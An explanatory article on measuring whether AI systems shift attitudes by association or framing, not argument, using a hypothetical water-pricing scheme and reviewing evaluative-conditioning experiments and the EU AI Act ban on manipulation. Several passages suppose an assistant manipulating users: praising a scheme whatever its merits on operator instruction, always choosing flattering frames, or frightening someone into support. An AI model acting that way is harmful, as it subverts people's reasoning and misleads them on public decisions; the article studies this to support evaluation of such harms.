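# Measuring whether AI systems change attitudes by association rather than argument

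## What it means to change an attitude without giving reasons

In psychology, an attitude is how favourably or unfavourably a person evaluates something, such as a product, a group or a policy. A commuter who dislikes the new bus timetable has an attitude to it, whether or not she could say why. People change their attitudes when they hear good reasons, but also when nobody has offered any. Car makers film their cars on empty mountain roads, for example, and candidates pose with dogs. Associative influence is a change in someone's attitude to a thing that comes from what the thing appears alongside, or from how somebody presents it, and not from reasons about it.

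An AI system that talks with people can also have this kind of influence, for instance by repeatedly mentioning something alongside pleasant words. Measurement is needed to show whether a given system does this and how much difference it makes. The results have practical consequences because AI developers have begun to test their models for manipulation, and the European Union prohibits some forms of it. This influence is difficult to measure because the same sentence often contains both reasons and associations.

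### Three replies about Tarn

Suppose a town is consulting its residents about a water-pricing scheme called Tarn. At present every litre costs the same. Under Tarn, a household would pay today's price for its first 300 litres a day and double for anything above that. Four households in five use less than 300 litres a day, so their bills would not change, while the rest would pay more.

A resident asks an AI assistant what Tarn is for, and the assistant replies: "Tarn charges double for water above 300 litres a day. That gives heavy users a reason to fix leaks, which should leave more in the reservoir in summer." This is an argument, so the resident can check the price, ask how much water the town loses to leaks, and reject the conclusion if it loses hardly any.

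Now suppose she asks only for something to do at the weekend, and the assistant replies, "The lake is warm, the bakery has fresh bread, and Tarn week opens on Saturday with music and sunshine." Nothing in the reply is relevant to how a town should charge for water. If she ends up liking Tarn a little more, it is because the reply paired the name with pleasant things. Psychologists call a change in liking that results from such a pairing "evaluative conditioning", and they disagree about the mental process behind it.

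Or the assistant might reply, "Four in five households would pay no more under Tarn." It could have given the same information by writing that one household in five would pay more. Framing means presenting the same matter in different words or with different aspects stressed. The standard example comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that some evidence suggests patients more often choose an operation when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate.

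### How a changed attitude shows up in data

The simplest way to find out what someone thinks of Tarn is to use an explicit measure, which is a direct question such as "How favourable are you to Tarn, from 0 to 100?" Its weakness is that it is open to demand effects, which are responses that participants give because they have guessed what the researcher expects. For example, a participant who rates Tarn, reads the lakeside message and then rates Tarn again may guess that the study is about the sunshine and add a few points to be helpful.

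With an implicit measure, researchers infer a person's attitude from speed, errors or indirect judgements instead of asking about it directly. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test, a participant sorts words with two keys. "Tarn" shares a key with pleasant words in one block of trials and with unpleasant words in another. If she sorts faster when Tarn is paired with the pleasant words, the researcher infers a favourable association. This requires inferring a feeling from a reaction time, a step that an explicit question does not need.

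Either kind of measure yields numbers for two groups, and Cohen's d expresses the gap between them in a form that allows comparison across scales:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose people who read the lakeside message rate Tarn at 56 on average and a control group rates it at 52, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. Then d = 4/20 = 0.2. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 58% of the lakeside readers rate Tarn above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The value of d doesn't show how the message changed the ratings, since the leak argument could also produce a d of 0.2.

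### Why the line is hard to draw

Checking whether a text contains a reason does not settle whether it changes attitudes by argument or by association, because texts with and without reasons can work in either way.

A pairing can itself be evidence. If a resident keeps hearing Tarn mentioned warmly, she may reasonably suspect that people who know the scheme like it. How much this should change her view depends on how much more often good schemes get warm mentions than bad ones do. Suppose good schemes get them 60% of the time and bad schemes 30%. If she started at even odds, one warm mention should raise her estimate that Tarn is good to two in three. But if the assistant's operator has instructed it to speak warmly of Tarn whatever its merits, the two percentages are equal and a warm mention shouldn't change her estimate. Whether the mention gives her a reason therefore depends on how it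 came about, which she usually can't tell because the words on the screen are the same in both cases.

How a speaker frames a fact can hint at what the speaker thinks of it. Someone who says "four in five would pay no more" seems to regard the increases as minor, while "one in five would pay more" sounds like a warning that they are steep. Neither conclusion follows from the numbers, but it is reasonable for a listener to take the hint, since in ordinary conversation people choose their words partly to signal what matters. Two arithmetically equivalent sentences can therefore leave readers with different beliefs about the facts. To attribute an effect to the wording alone, a researcher needs information equivalence, the condition that both versions lead readers to the same factual beliefs.

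Arguments can also influence people by means other than the reasons they give. The leak argument ends with a full reservoir in summer, which is both a predicted benefit and a pleasant image, and it leaves out the households that would pay more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about purely informational "nudges" (small, deliberate changes to how a choice is presented). Even accurate information might manipulate people, depending on what is included.

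A frame can be objectionable even though every description must have one. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or fatality first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a crowded subway car, in which passengers are bound to bump into one another. A man who uses the crowding to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors cannot excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, an assistant has to describe Tarn somehow, but it would still matter if it picked the flattering description every time.

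### Rational persuasion and manipulation

People who evaluate AI systems mostly use a different pair of terms, rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats both as kinds of persuasion, which it defines as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. The two differ in how they work. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation deliberately gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information.

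Other accounts use different criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats influence as manipulative when the person lacks full awareness or understanding of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, distinguishes reasons that a person can consciously evaluate from emotional framing, which can work through feelings and side cues instead of the merits of an argument. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's plain-language announcement of its research, defines manipulation partly by its result, as tricking people into harmful choices. King contrasts a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad decision about their health with one that supplies facts for a good decision.

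These differences affect what a tester should look for. On King's wording, an assistant that frightens a resident into supporting Tarn has not manipulated her if Tarn turns out to be in her interests. Akbulut and colleagues would count this as manipulation because they separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm arises only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against her interests.

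Researchers measure each harm through a proxy. The proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model produces manipulative cues. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after exposure to the model, compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues call this "persuasive" efficacy because the change they record may come from honest arguments as well as manipulative cues. The leak argument and the lakeside message would both increase measured efficacy.

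Associative influence and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same. A false claim that Tarn will halve everyone's bill is manipulative, but it isn't associative influence because it offers a reason, even if a bad one. A model might also describe Tarn warmly simply because its training text was favorable, which could shift attitudes by association without any person or machine deliberately subverting anything.

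### Is all non-rational influence manipulative?

Philosophers have found it too broad to define manipulation as influence by non-rational means, though the definition seems natural if manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects counterexamples, cases of non-rational influence that it would be odd to call manipulation. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end, which works more on feeling than on fact. Someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to make a good impression, though one good suit is thin evidence for it.

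Widening "reason" to include emotional appeals does not help much, because one must still say which emotional appeals are acceptable, which was the original problem. A more promising approach is to consider how the influence affects a person's thinking. Jason Hanna proposes that manipulation uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Robert Noggle, in an early version of a related view, held that beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention each have a standard to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short by giving someone false beliefs, provoking emotions that don't fit the situation, or drawing attention to what matters less.

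This reply handles the hard cases fairly well. Disgust at a diseased lung fits the facts about smoking, but the Marlboro man invites a feeling that does not, because advertisers attached his vigour to a product that causes lung cancer. A photograph of the town's cracked, empty reservoir beside the word "Tarn" might make a real shortage vivid, whereas fresh bread has no connection with water prices. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, there are several notions of a reason (objective, subjective, moral, prudential), and the reply does not settle which of them manipulation interferes with.

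An experiment can show that the reservoir photograph and the lakeside message each raised ratings of Tarn by four points, but deciding which rise was fitting requires a prior judgement about Tarn and about water. This is a good reason to keep "associative influence" as a neutral, causal term and to treat the charge of manipulation as a further claim that needs its own support.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

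Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the provision's other conditions are also met. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques; the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the wider wording to amendments from the European Parliament. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the wording on manipulation unchanged. It only added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

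The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the text. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. Several passages are directly relevant to association and framing.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper written while the law was still in draft, discusses a narrow definition of "subliminal", under which the person must be unaware of the stimulus itself, and argues for a broader one. The narrow definition would exclude the lakeside message because every word of it is in plain view. The European Commission's guidelines also refer to people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. This might cover the message, although most of the guidelines' examples are images or sounds too brief, faint or well hidden to notice. Under "purposefully manipulative"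 techniques, the guidelines list background audio or images that alter a user's mood, which is about as close as they come to describing associative influence. On framing, they note that under EU consumer law even accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Persuasion that appeals to feelings can still be lawful, provided that the system is open about its aims and supports an informed choice.

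The conditions must all hold, with a plausible causal link between them. An effect is enough, even if no one intended it. Each condition depends on something that is measurable, at least in principle.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | What one would measure | In the Tarn case |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | How often the cues occur, and whether people notice them or their effect | The share of replies that put Tarn beside irrelevant pleasant words |
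| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | What people understand about their options and the risks, with and without the cues | Whether residents can still say who would pay more |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | The difference in decisions between an exposed group and a control group | Responses to the consultation |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The severity, spread, duration and reversibility of the loss | Bills that some households cannot afford |

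Authorities can fill in the table without running an experiment. The European Commission accepts a sufficient indication that the effects are likely, based on the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and what people know about the system's real-life impact. Authorities usually assess the effect on the "average" individual in the affected group, but they may consider particular people when the manipulation is personalised.

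A shift from 52 to 56 on a rating scale would fall far short of the threshold, because it is a change of attitude and the law requires a changed decision and then significant harm. The European Commission even says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since any discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. But its criteria for significant harm include cumulative effects and the number of people affected, so a shift that is trivial in one reader could still count towards a case if it lasted, changed what people did, and occurred across a whole town.

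## Laboratory experiments that pair neutral things with pleasant or unpleasant ones

The lakeside message about Tarn combines a name, fresh bread, good weather and a town the reader may already like. Psychologists who study evaluative conditioning use much simpler pairings. They take something people have no opinion about (the target), show it repeatedly beside something pleasant or unpleasant (the valenced stimulus), and then ask people how much they like the target.

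### The steps of a standard experiment

In *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988) used each student's own ratings to select photographs of faces for that student. Each of the 32 students rated the photographs one by one on a scale from −100 (very disliked) to +100 (very liked). The three faces a student liked most and the three she liked least became the pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. The targets came from the faces she had rated between −20 and +20, since a target that starts near zero can move in either direction. Other researchers use pictures nobody has seen before, such as the grey computer-generated fractals in two experiments by Lazar, Rougier and colleagues (2026) in *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning*.

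Next the experimenter decides which target to pair with what. Baeyens and colleagues gave each student three targets paired with liked faces, three with disliked faces and three with other neutral faces. The neutral pairs were a necessary control, since people sometimes come to like a thing simply because they have seen it often. Ratings of all the targets together rose by about 5 points after the pairings, and in one of the four groups ratings of the targets with neutral partners rose from 2.5 to 16.8. A rise after pleasant pairings therefore means little unless it is compared with the change for targets that appeared equally often with other partners.

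Baeyens and colleagues matched targets to partners by eye, based on facial resemblance, and acknowledged they had no evidence that the matching had worked. Rotating the pairs is safer. Lazar and colleagues prepared eight versions of their experiment so that, across participants, every fractal was paired with every pleasant and unpleasant stimulus. This counterbalancing keeps the appeal of an unusually pretty fractal from being mistaken for an effect of pairing.

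Baeyens and colleagues showed each pair 10 times in random order, with one face appearing for a second and its partner following shortly after. Lazar and colleagues showed the two pictures together for 3.5 seconds, eight times per pair. More pairings generally strengthen the effect, but Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which it stopped growing after about 20.

Experimenters usually try to hide the purpose of the study. Baeyens and colleagues told their students that the study was about diagnosing depression and attached electrodes to two of their fingers, so that the faces seemed to be part of a skin-response measurement. Studies with words often use filler trials, which pair extra names with neutral words to make the pattern harder to spot. Lazar and colleagues were more open about the pairs, telling participants to look at both pictures because questions would follow.

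Finally, participants rate each target on its own, so that they are not just reacting to the pleasant picture next to it. In one group that Baeyens and colleagues tested, ratings rose from about 5 to 25 for targets with liked partners and fell from about −4 to −16 for targets with disliked partners. Ratings for targets with neutral partners stayed just below zero.

### From ratings to an effect size

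Suppose a researcher invents two names for a water scheme, Tarn and Velm. Three participants see Tarn with pleasant words and Velm with unpleasant ones, and three others see the reverse. Afterwards all six rate both names from 0 to 100. (A real study would need far more people.)

| Participant | Name seen with pleasant words | Rating of that name | Rating of the name seen with unpleasant words | Difference |
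|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarn | 71 | 62 | 9 |
| 2 | Tarn | 56 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | Tarn | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| 4 | Velm | 41 | 38 | 3 |
| 5 | Velm | 51 | 45 | 6 |
| 6 | Velm | 56 | 59 | −3 |
| Mean | | 56 | 50 | 6 |

The effect of pairing is 6 points, but the gap averages 10 points among participants 1 to 3 and 2 points among participants 4 to 6. If that difference isn't due to chance, people prefer the sound of "Tarn" by 4 points whichever words it is paired with. This preference widens the gap when Tarn has the pleasant words and narrows it when Velm does. Averaging over the two halves cancels the preference, whereas a researcher who had always paired Tarn with the pleasant words would have reported an effect of 10 points.

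The ratings in each column have a standard deviation of 10, so d = 6/10 = 0.6. Some researchers divide instead by the standard deviation of the differences, which is 6 here, and get d = 1.0 from the same six people. The differences vary less because someone who rates one name generously tends to rate the other generously too, and subtracting one rating from the other removes that shared generosity. Both calculations are legitimate, but anyone comparing two published values needs to know which one each study used.

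The d of 0.6 is the difference between ratings after pairing with pleasant words and ratings after pairing with unpleasant ones. If the two kinds of words moved ratings equally far in opposite directions, the pleasant words account for only 3 points, or a d of 0.3. An assistant that speaks warmly of Tarn without criticizing anything else would be using only the pleasant half of the effect.

### How large the effects are

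Effects can differ a good deal even between experiments by the same team. In their first experiment, Lazar and colleagues showed 274 students fractals paired with emotional photographs of many kinds. Ratings of fractals paired with pleasant photographs and those paired with unpleasant ones differed by d = 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.73). In the second experiment, with 294 people, they used happy and angry faces instead and moved the fractal to the middle of the screen. The difference fell to d = 0.22 (0.11 to 0.34). They mainly wanted to know whether anxious people respond differently to pairings, and found no clear sign of this in either experiment.

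Pleasant and unpleasant pairings need not have equally strong effects either. Uram and Balas (2026), in *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*, paired simple geometric figures with photographs of average-weight or obese bodies in an online experiment with 146 people. The participants had rated the average-weight bodies as pleasant and the obese ones as unpleasant. On a scale from −10 to +10, liking for figures shown with average-weight bodies rose from −0.05 to 0.88. Liking for figures shown with obese bodies fell from 0.02 to −0.40, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Dividing the final gap of 1.28 points by the spread of the ratings gives a d of about 0.36.

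*Evaluative conditioning in humans*, a meta-analysis by Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), pooled 214 studies and found a mean effect size (d) of 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.582. That interval describes only the average. About 70% of the variance between studies came from real differences in the size of the effect, and the rest from sampling error, or chance differences in who took part. A rough calculation from these figures, treating all the studies as equally precise, gives the true effects a standard deviation of about 0.36. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.2 and 1.2. The average is therefore a poor guess for any particular procedure, and a chatbot's warm mentions differ from most of these procedures in many ways.

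Hofmann and colleagues traced some of the variation to how researchers ran their studies. Effects were larger when the valenced stimulus was plainly visible than when it was shown too briefly to notice, and larger among people who were highly aware of which stimuli were paired. They were smaller after a run of trials in which the target appeared alone. They were also larger on explicit measures than on implicit ones, which is a little worrying because explicit measures are so open to demand effects. But implicit measures could also give smaller effects because they are noisier.

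Publication bias could have raised the average too. If journals prefer positive results, the studies that meta-analysts can find will tend to show larger effects than the full set of studies would. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only when the observed d is at least about 0.64. If the true d were 0.2, every significant positive result from an experiment of that size would be at least three times too large.

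If another 100 studies sat unpublished and their effects averaged zero, the mean would fall from 0.52 to 0.35, counting every study equally. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 900 such studies, which is hard to believe. But researchers can also inflate results within a published study, for example by leaving out a measure that didn't work, and counting missing studies won't correct for that. Uram and Balas describe research on body image in which promising early results were followed by null ones as researchers ran larger studies and registered their plans in advance. It seems reasonable to treat 0.52 as somewhat too high without concluding that the effect is imaginary.

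### Names paired with spoken words

Experiments that use fractals or faces bear little resemblance to a conversation with an assistant. Those that use words are closer to one, and they are among the oldest. *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning* (Staats and Staats, 1958) describes two experiments with 93 psychology students, who believed they were learning two lists at once.

In the first experiment, six national names appeared on a screen, 18 times each. About a second after each name appeared, the experimenter spoke a word and the students repeated it aloud. For half the students, "Dutch" was paired with words such as "gift", "sacred" and "happy", and "Swedish" with words such as "bitter", "ugly" and "failure". For the other half, the experimenter swapped the two names. The remaining four names were fillers, paired with words like "chair" and "twelve". The experimenter used each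 of the 108 words only once, so the words that followed "Dutch" had only their tone in common, and no single word could become linked to the name.

The students then rated the names from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant). Averaged over both halves of the sample, the name with pleasant words scored 2.25 and the name with unpleasant words 3.05. The second experiment used "Tom" and "Bill" in the same way, with scores of 2.25 and 3.77. Dividing each difference by the spread within the groups gives a d of roughly 0.7 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second.

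"Dutch" had an average rating of 2.67 whether it was paired with pleasant or unpleasant words, so the whole difference came from "Swedish". Perhaps one group of students rated more generously overall, which would have hidden a fall in "Dutch" and exaggerated the rise in "Swedish". Staats and Staats noticed the difference between the groups but could not explain it. They also excluded 17 students who reported noticing how the names and words were paired, then dropped four more at random to keep the groups equal.

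Page (1969) argued that the effect was an artifact of the experimental situation. He found that ratings tracked students' awareness of what the experimenter wanted more closely than their awareness of the pairings. The results also depended on how much psychology the students had learned, judged by the time of the semester. This is a serious objection to experiments in which psychology students rate "Dutch" minutes after hearing it paired with "happy" 18 times.

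Staats and Staats thought their results applied to ordinary language. On their account, the sentence "Dutch people are honest" transfers the good feeling of "honest" to "Dutch". It may do so, but it also gives a reason to think well of Dutch people, and a higher rating wouldn't show whether the reason or the pleasant word caused it. The spoken lists avoid this problem because "Dutch" followed by "gift" is not a claim about Dutch people. Text from a language model consists mostly of sentences, so it has the same problem.

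### Invented words in short passages

Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020), in *How emotion is learned*, used connected text for the pairing. Participants read nine invented words, such as "plurk", in five short passages each. The last sentence of a passage was the same for everyone, for example that some people dug a hole with a plurk, but the text before it varied in tone. Some participants read that friends were planting flowers, some that people were working outdoors, and some that murderers had a body to get rid of. For a given participant, each word had the same tone in all five of its passages, and the researchers rotated words and tones across participants.

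Afterwards participants rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). In the first laboratory group, words from unpleasant passages averaged 4.95, words from neutral passages 5.45 and words from pleasant passages 5.87. An online sample of 113 people showed much the same pattern, and Snefjella and colleagues put the gap between words from pleasant and unpleasant passages at about 0.8 points. Other people rated the passages about 3.6 points apart, so the words took on a little under a quarter of the passages' difference in tone.

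The effect nearly disappeared with a second set of passages, which the researchers had made easier to read. It returned with a third set, at about half the original size (0.4 points). Snefjella and colleagues suggest that the second set may have failed because its pleasant and unpleasant passages were not different enough. Their own figures make this explanation hard to accept, because the third set had the widest contrast of all and still produced a smaller effect than the first. Something else about the texts must matter, but nobody has identified it.

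This is probably the laboratory work that most resembles an assistant mentioning an unfamiliar scheme in several replies, but it differs in two ways. Participants knew that the researchers would test them on the new words, so they read more attentively than most people read a chatbot's small talk. Also, a reader who meets a tool five times in grim circumstances might sensibly guess that the tool itself is grim. The passages don't say this outright, but people learn what words mean by making such guesses.

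### Words with a history

A writer can also use associations that readers already have. In everyday English, the verb "cause" tends to come before words for bad things, such as "problems", "death" and "damage". Linguists call this tendency semantic prosody. A word has negative prosody if it usually appears with unpleasant words and positive prosody if it usually appears with pleasant ones. People rate "cause" itself as almost exactly neutral, at 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 9. In *Semantic prosody*, Hauser and Schwarz (2023) review experiments in which they replaced such a word with a near-synonym and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

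| What participants read about | Words compared | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substance that leads to "endocrination", a made-up medical outcome | "causes" or "produces" | 405 | 72.9% thought the outcome bad after "causes", 48.5% after "produces" |
| A politician whose law led to additional work for middle-class families | "caused" or "produced" | 601 | Families' expected liking of the law, from 1 to 7: 3.0 after "caused", 5.3 after "produced" |
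| A man who came back changed | "utterly" or "totally" | 651 | Standardised impression of him: −0.10 after "utterly", 0.11 after "totally" |
| A bank's slogan | "lend" or "loan" | 607 | Liking of the slogan, from 1 to 5: 3.21 with "lend", 2.99 with "loan" |

The politician's result is by far the largest, and it may have a simpler explanation. A law that "produced additional work" sounds as if it created jobs, whereas one that "caused additional work" sounds like a nuisance. If participants read the sentences that way, the two versions did not give them the same information. "Utterly" and "totally" are a cleaner comparison, with a gap of about a fifth of a standardised point.

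Even with a clean pair of synonyms, readers may take "causes" as a hint that the writer regards endocrination as bad. Hauser and Schwarz have some evidence that this inference doesn't fully explain the effect. In a separate study, people who had just seen a word with negative prosody were quicker to classify unpleasant words and pictures as bad, although they had no writer's intentions to infer. This shows that such words quickly call up unpleasant associations, but not that those associations, rather than a guess about the writer, determined what people thought of endocrination.

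Hauser and Schwarz tested only a few words, but in a rough search of 13,772 English words, they found 307 whose tone differs noticeably from that of the words they usually appear with. They also point out that common tools for scoring the tone of a text rely on lists of words that people have rated one at a time. Such a tool scores "cause" as neutral, so anyone who used it to check how warmly an assistant writes about Tarn would miss this kind of slant. Methods that learn from which words occur together can detect it.

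### Pens and music

The experiments described so far all measured ratings. In 1982 the marketing researcher Gerald Gorn reported that a single pairing could change what people choose. Students saw a slide of a pen while they heard music they were likely to enjoy or dislike, and then took a pen to keep. They were almost three times as likely to take the advertised colour after pleasant music as after unpleasant music. Textbooks soon cited the study as proof that advertising works by conditioning.

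Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. Pitt and Abratt (1988), in *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, tried it with products that people find embarrassing and failed. Kellaris and Cox (1989), in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising*, examined Gorn's procedure. Gorn had told his students that the study was about music for a pen commercial, and he had them walk to one side of the room or the other to collect their pen. The students might have guessed from these details what he was looking for.

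Kellaris and Cox first ran a version that gave students fewer clues about its purpose. They showed 299 students a yellow pen while playing either Mozart or a piece by Milhaud that most students disliked, then passed round a box of yellow and white pens. The two colours of pen wrote in different inks, so the researchers could later tell from each questionnaire which pen the student had chosen. Of those who heard Mozart, 56% chose the yellow pen, compared with 59% of those who heard Milhaud.

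They then described Gorn's procedure to 136 other students and asked them to imagine the slides and the music. No music was played, but 64% of those who imagined pleasant music chose the advertised pen, against 36% of those who imagined unpleasant music. People could evidently produce Gorn's result just by working out how they ought to behave.

That makes a demand effect plausible, but the results of a third experiment are harder to explain that way. Kellaris and Cox repeated Gorn's procedure exactly with 88 students, using the Beatles as the pleasant music and an Indian raga as the unpleasant music. If students can guess from the procedure which pen they are expected to choose, they should have done so here too. Yet 54% chose the advertised pen after the Beatles and 49% after the raga, which is not a reliable difference, so neither conditioning nor a demand effect reliably appeared with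 real music. Perhaps students guess the experiment's purpose more easily from a written description of "pleasant music" than from hearing the music.

Later attempts to replicate the original result have found little or no effect. FORRT's *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists two. In 2014 Vermeulen and colleagues ran three studies that together showed no effect. In 2015 Vermeulen and Beukeboom found a weak effect for products that people choose without much thought and none for products they care more about. The 2015 result is sometimes counted as a success, but the effect was much smaller than the original threefold difference in choices. At best, a single pleasant pairing seems to influence choices that people care little about.

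### What a pairing experiment can establish

If researchers randomly assign which neutral things are paired with pleasant or unpleasant ones, or rotate the pairings across participants, and ratings then differ by pairing, the pairing caused the difference. Few other studies of attitudes can support a causal claim so simply. The claim applies only to ratings, though. Staats and Staats noted that their results concerned the names and did not directly show that anyone would treat a Dutch person differently.

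It is much harder to say how the pairings changed what participants liked. Baeyens and colleagues believed that liking can transfer from one picture to another without the person drawing any conclusion. They also described a rival explanation, in which the person reasons, "This face comes before one I dislike, so I dislike this one." Lazar and colleagues lean towards an explanation of this second kind, in which pairing works because people form and accept a belief about what goes with what. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so a shift in liking after pairings doesn't prove that the influence bypassed anyone's reasoning. De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, suggests that different processes may produce the effect on different occasions, which would help to explain why findings about when it occurs conflict so often.

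The standard design also reveals little about subjects on which people have already made up their minds. A resident who has argued with her neighbours about water bills for a year has far stronger feelings about the word "Tarn" than a student has about a fractal. "Dutch" and "Tom" were at least familiar, but few of those students can have had much at stake in them. Baeyens and colleagues went further and used as targets only faces that a student had rated as roughly neutral. They used the faces she strongly disliked as unpleasant partners, so they never found out whether pairing those faces with pleasant ones could have improved her opinion of them.

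## Whether pairing works on people who do not notice it

A resident who has chatted with the assistant all summer might notice that it always seems to mention Tarn next to something nice. Her neighbour might read the same replies without noticing this. If he also comes to like Tarn more, he probably didn't reason his way there, because he doesn't know about the pairing he would have had to reason from. Psychologists therefore use contingency awareness as their main test between theories of evaluative conditioning. A person has contingency awareness if she knows which target appeared with which valenced stimulus, or at least whether the target was paired with pleasant or unpleasant stimuli.

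Testing people who do not notice the pairing also helps rule out demand effects. Participants can try to give the researcher the expected result only if they know which target they are supposed to like more. Demand effects would therefore not explain a change in people who had noticed nothing, but they are a possible explanation for many of the results from studies with pens, music and national names.

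### What the theories predict

The oldest idea is that seeing two things together is enough to link them in memory, so that later seeing one brings back the feeling associated with the other. On this view, which Baeyens and colleagues favoured, the link should form whether or not the person notices the pairing. Dual-process accounts include these automatic links but add a second process, in which people draw conclusions from what they have noticed, so a rating can reflect both.

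According to the misattribution account, people mistake the source of a feeling. A photograph of a puppy slightly lifts a viewer's mood, and if she is looking at the word "Tarn" at that moment, she may mistake the feeling for a reaction to Tarn. She is most likely to make this mistake when she doesn't know the true source, so awareness of the pairing should weaken the effect, as Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*.

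In the propositional account, which De Houwer has done much to develop, people form a belief about how two things are related, such as "Tarn goes with good things", and use it when someone asks what they think of Tarn. The account involves no automatic links, and people can't form the belief without noticing the pairing. In a closely related account, people rate a target by recalling whether the things paired with it were pleasant.

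Besides awareness, these accounts differ on what happens when a text states how two things are related. "Tarn causes shortages" and "Tarn prevents shortages" both put Tarn beside an unpleasant word, and someone can appear beside a villain as his friend or as his enemy. The accounts also differ on what happens when a researcher tells people that a target goes with pleasant pictures but never shows them the two together.

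| Account | Nobody notices the pairing | The text says the two are opposed | People only hear about the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic links | Liking still changes | Liking still moves towards the partner | Little or no change |
| Dual-process | Links still change liking | Reasoning can reverse the effect, while links pull the other way | Reasoning can change liking |
| Misattributed feeling | Liking changes at least as much | Liking still moves towards the partner | No change, since there is no feeling to misplace |
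| Propositional | No change | The effect reverses | Liking changes |
| What experiments have found | No reliable change, though some researchers defend a small one | The effect can reverse | Liking changes |

The two right-hand columns count against any account that relies on links or misplaced feelings alone. Ingendahl and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants learned that a target was the opposite of its partner, and their liking for the target moved away from their liking for the partner instead of towards it. Hütter and De Houwer found that instructions that merely described the pairings could produce a pattern that researchers had taken as a sign of conditioning without memory. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) count this finding against the idea that the pattern comes from automatic links in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*.

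Neither result refutes the dual-process view. A reversal may only mean that reasoning outweighed a link that had still formed, and the sentence "Tarn will appear with pleasant pictures" is itself a small pairing of "Tarn" with "pleasant". The dual-process and propositional accounts differ more clearly in their predictions for people who did not notice the pairing, because those people cannot reason about it. If links form by themselves, the pairing should still have some effect on them.

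### The surveillance task

In 2001 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published the experiment that defenders of unnoticed conditioning have cited most. Their procedure, the surveillance task, shows people the pairs in full view while giving them something else to do. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat the experiment with far more people. Olson and Fazio helped with the design and approved the final plan.

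A student sits at a computer and presses the space bar whenever one particular Pokémon appears. She sees 430 screens of images and words, one every second and a half, which takes about 11 minutes. Most screens are blank or show filler, such as the word "umbrella". On 20 screens scattered among these, one unfamiliar Pokémon appears with a pleasant word or picture (such as the word "relaxing"), and on another 20, a second unfamiliar Pokémon appears with an unpleasant one. The student has no reason to pay attention to these two target Pokémon, because neither is the one she is looking for.

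She then fills in two personality questionnaires, which put a little time between the pairings and the test. Next she sees 30 pairs of images and quickly chooses the one she prefers in each. Ten of these choices involve the targets, and they give a preference score between −10 and +10. Positive scores mean she favours the Pokémon with the pleasant partners. The researchers ask what she noticed only after this test.

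The experiment was worth repeating because publication bias may have inflated the earlier results. Moran and colleagues found 23 earlier studies that used the task, in ten papers, with an average effect of 0.20 (Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size). The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. A statistical model that allowed for this bias reduced the average to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

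### Twelve laboratories and four definitions of "aware"

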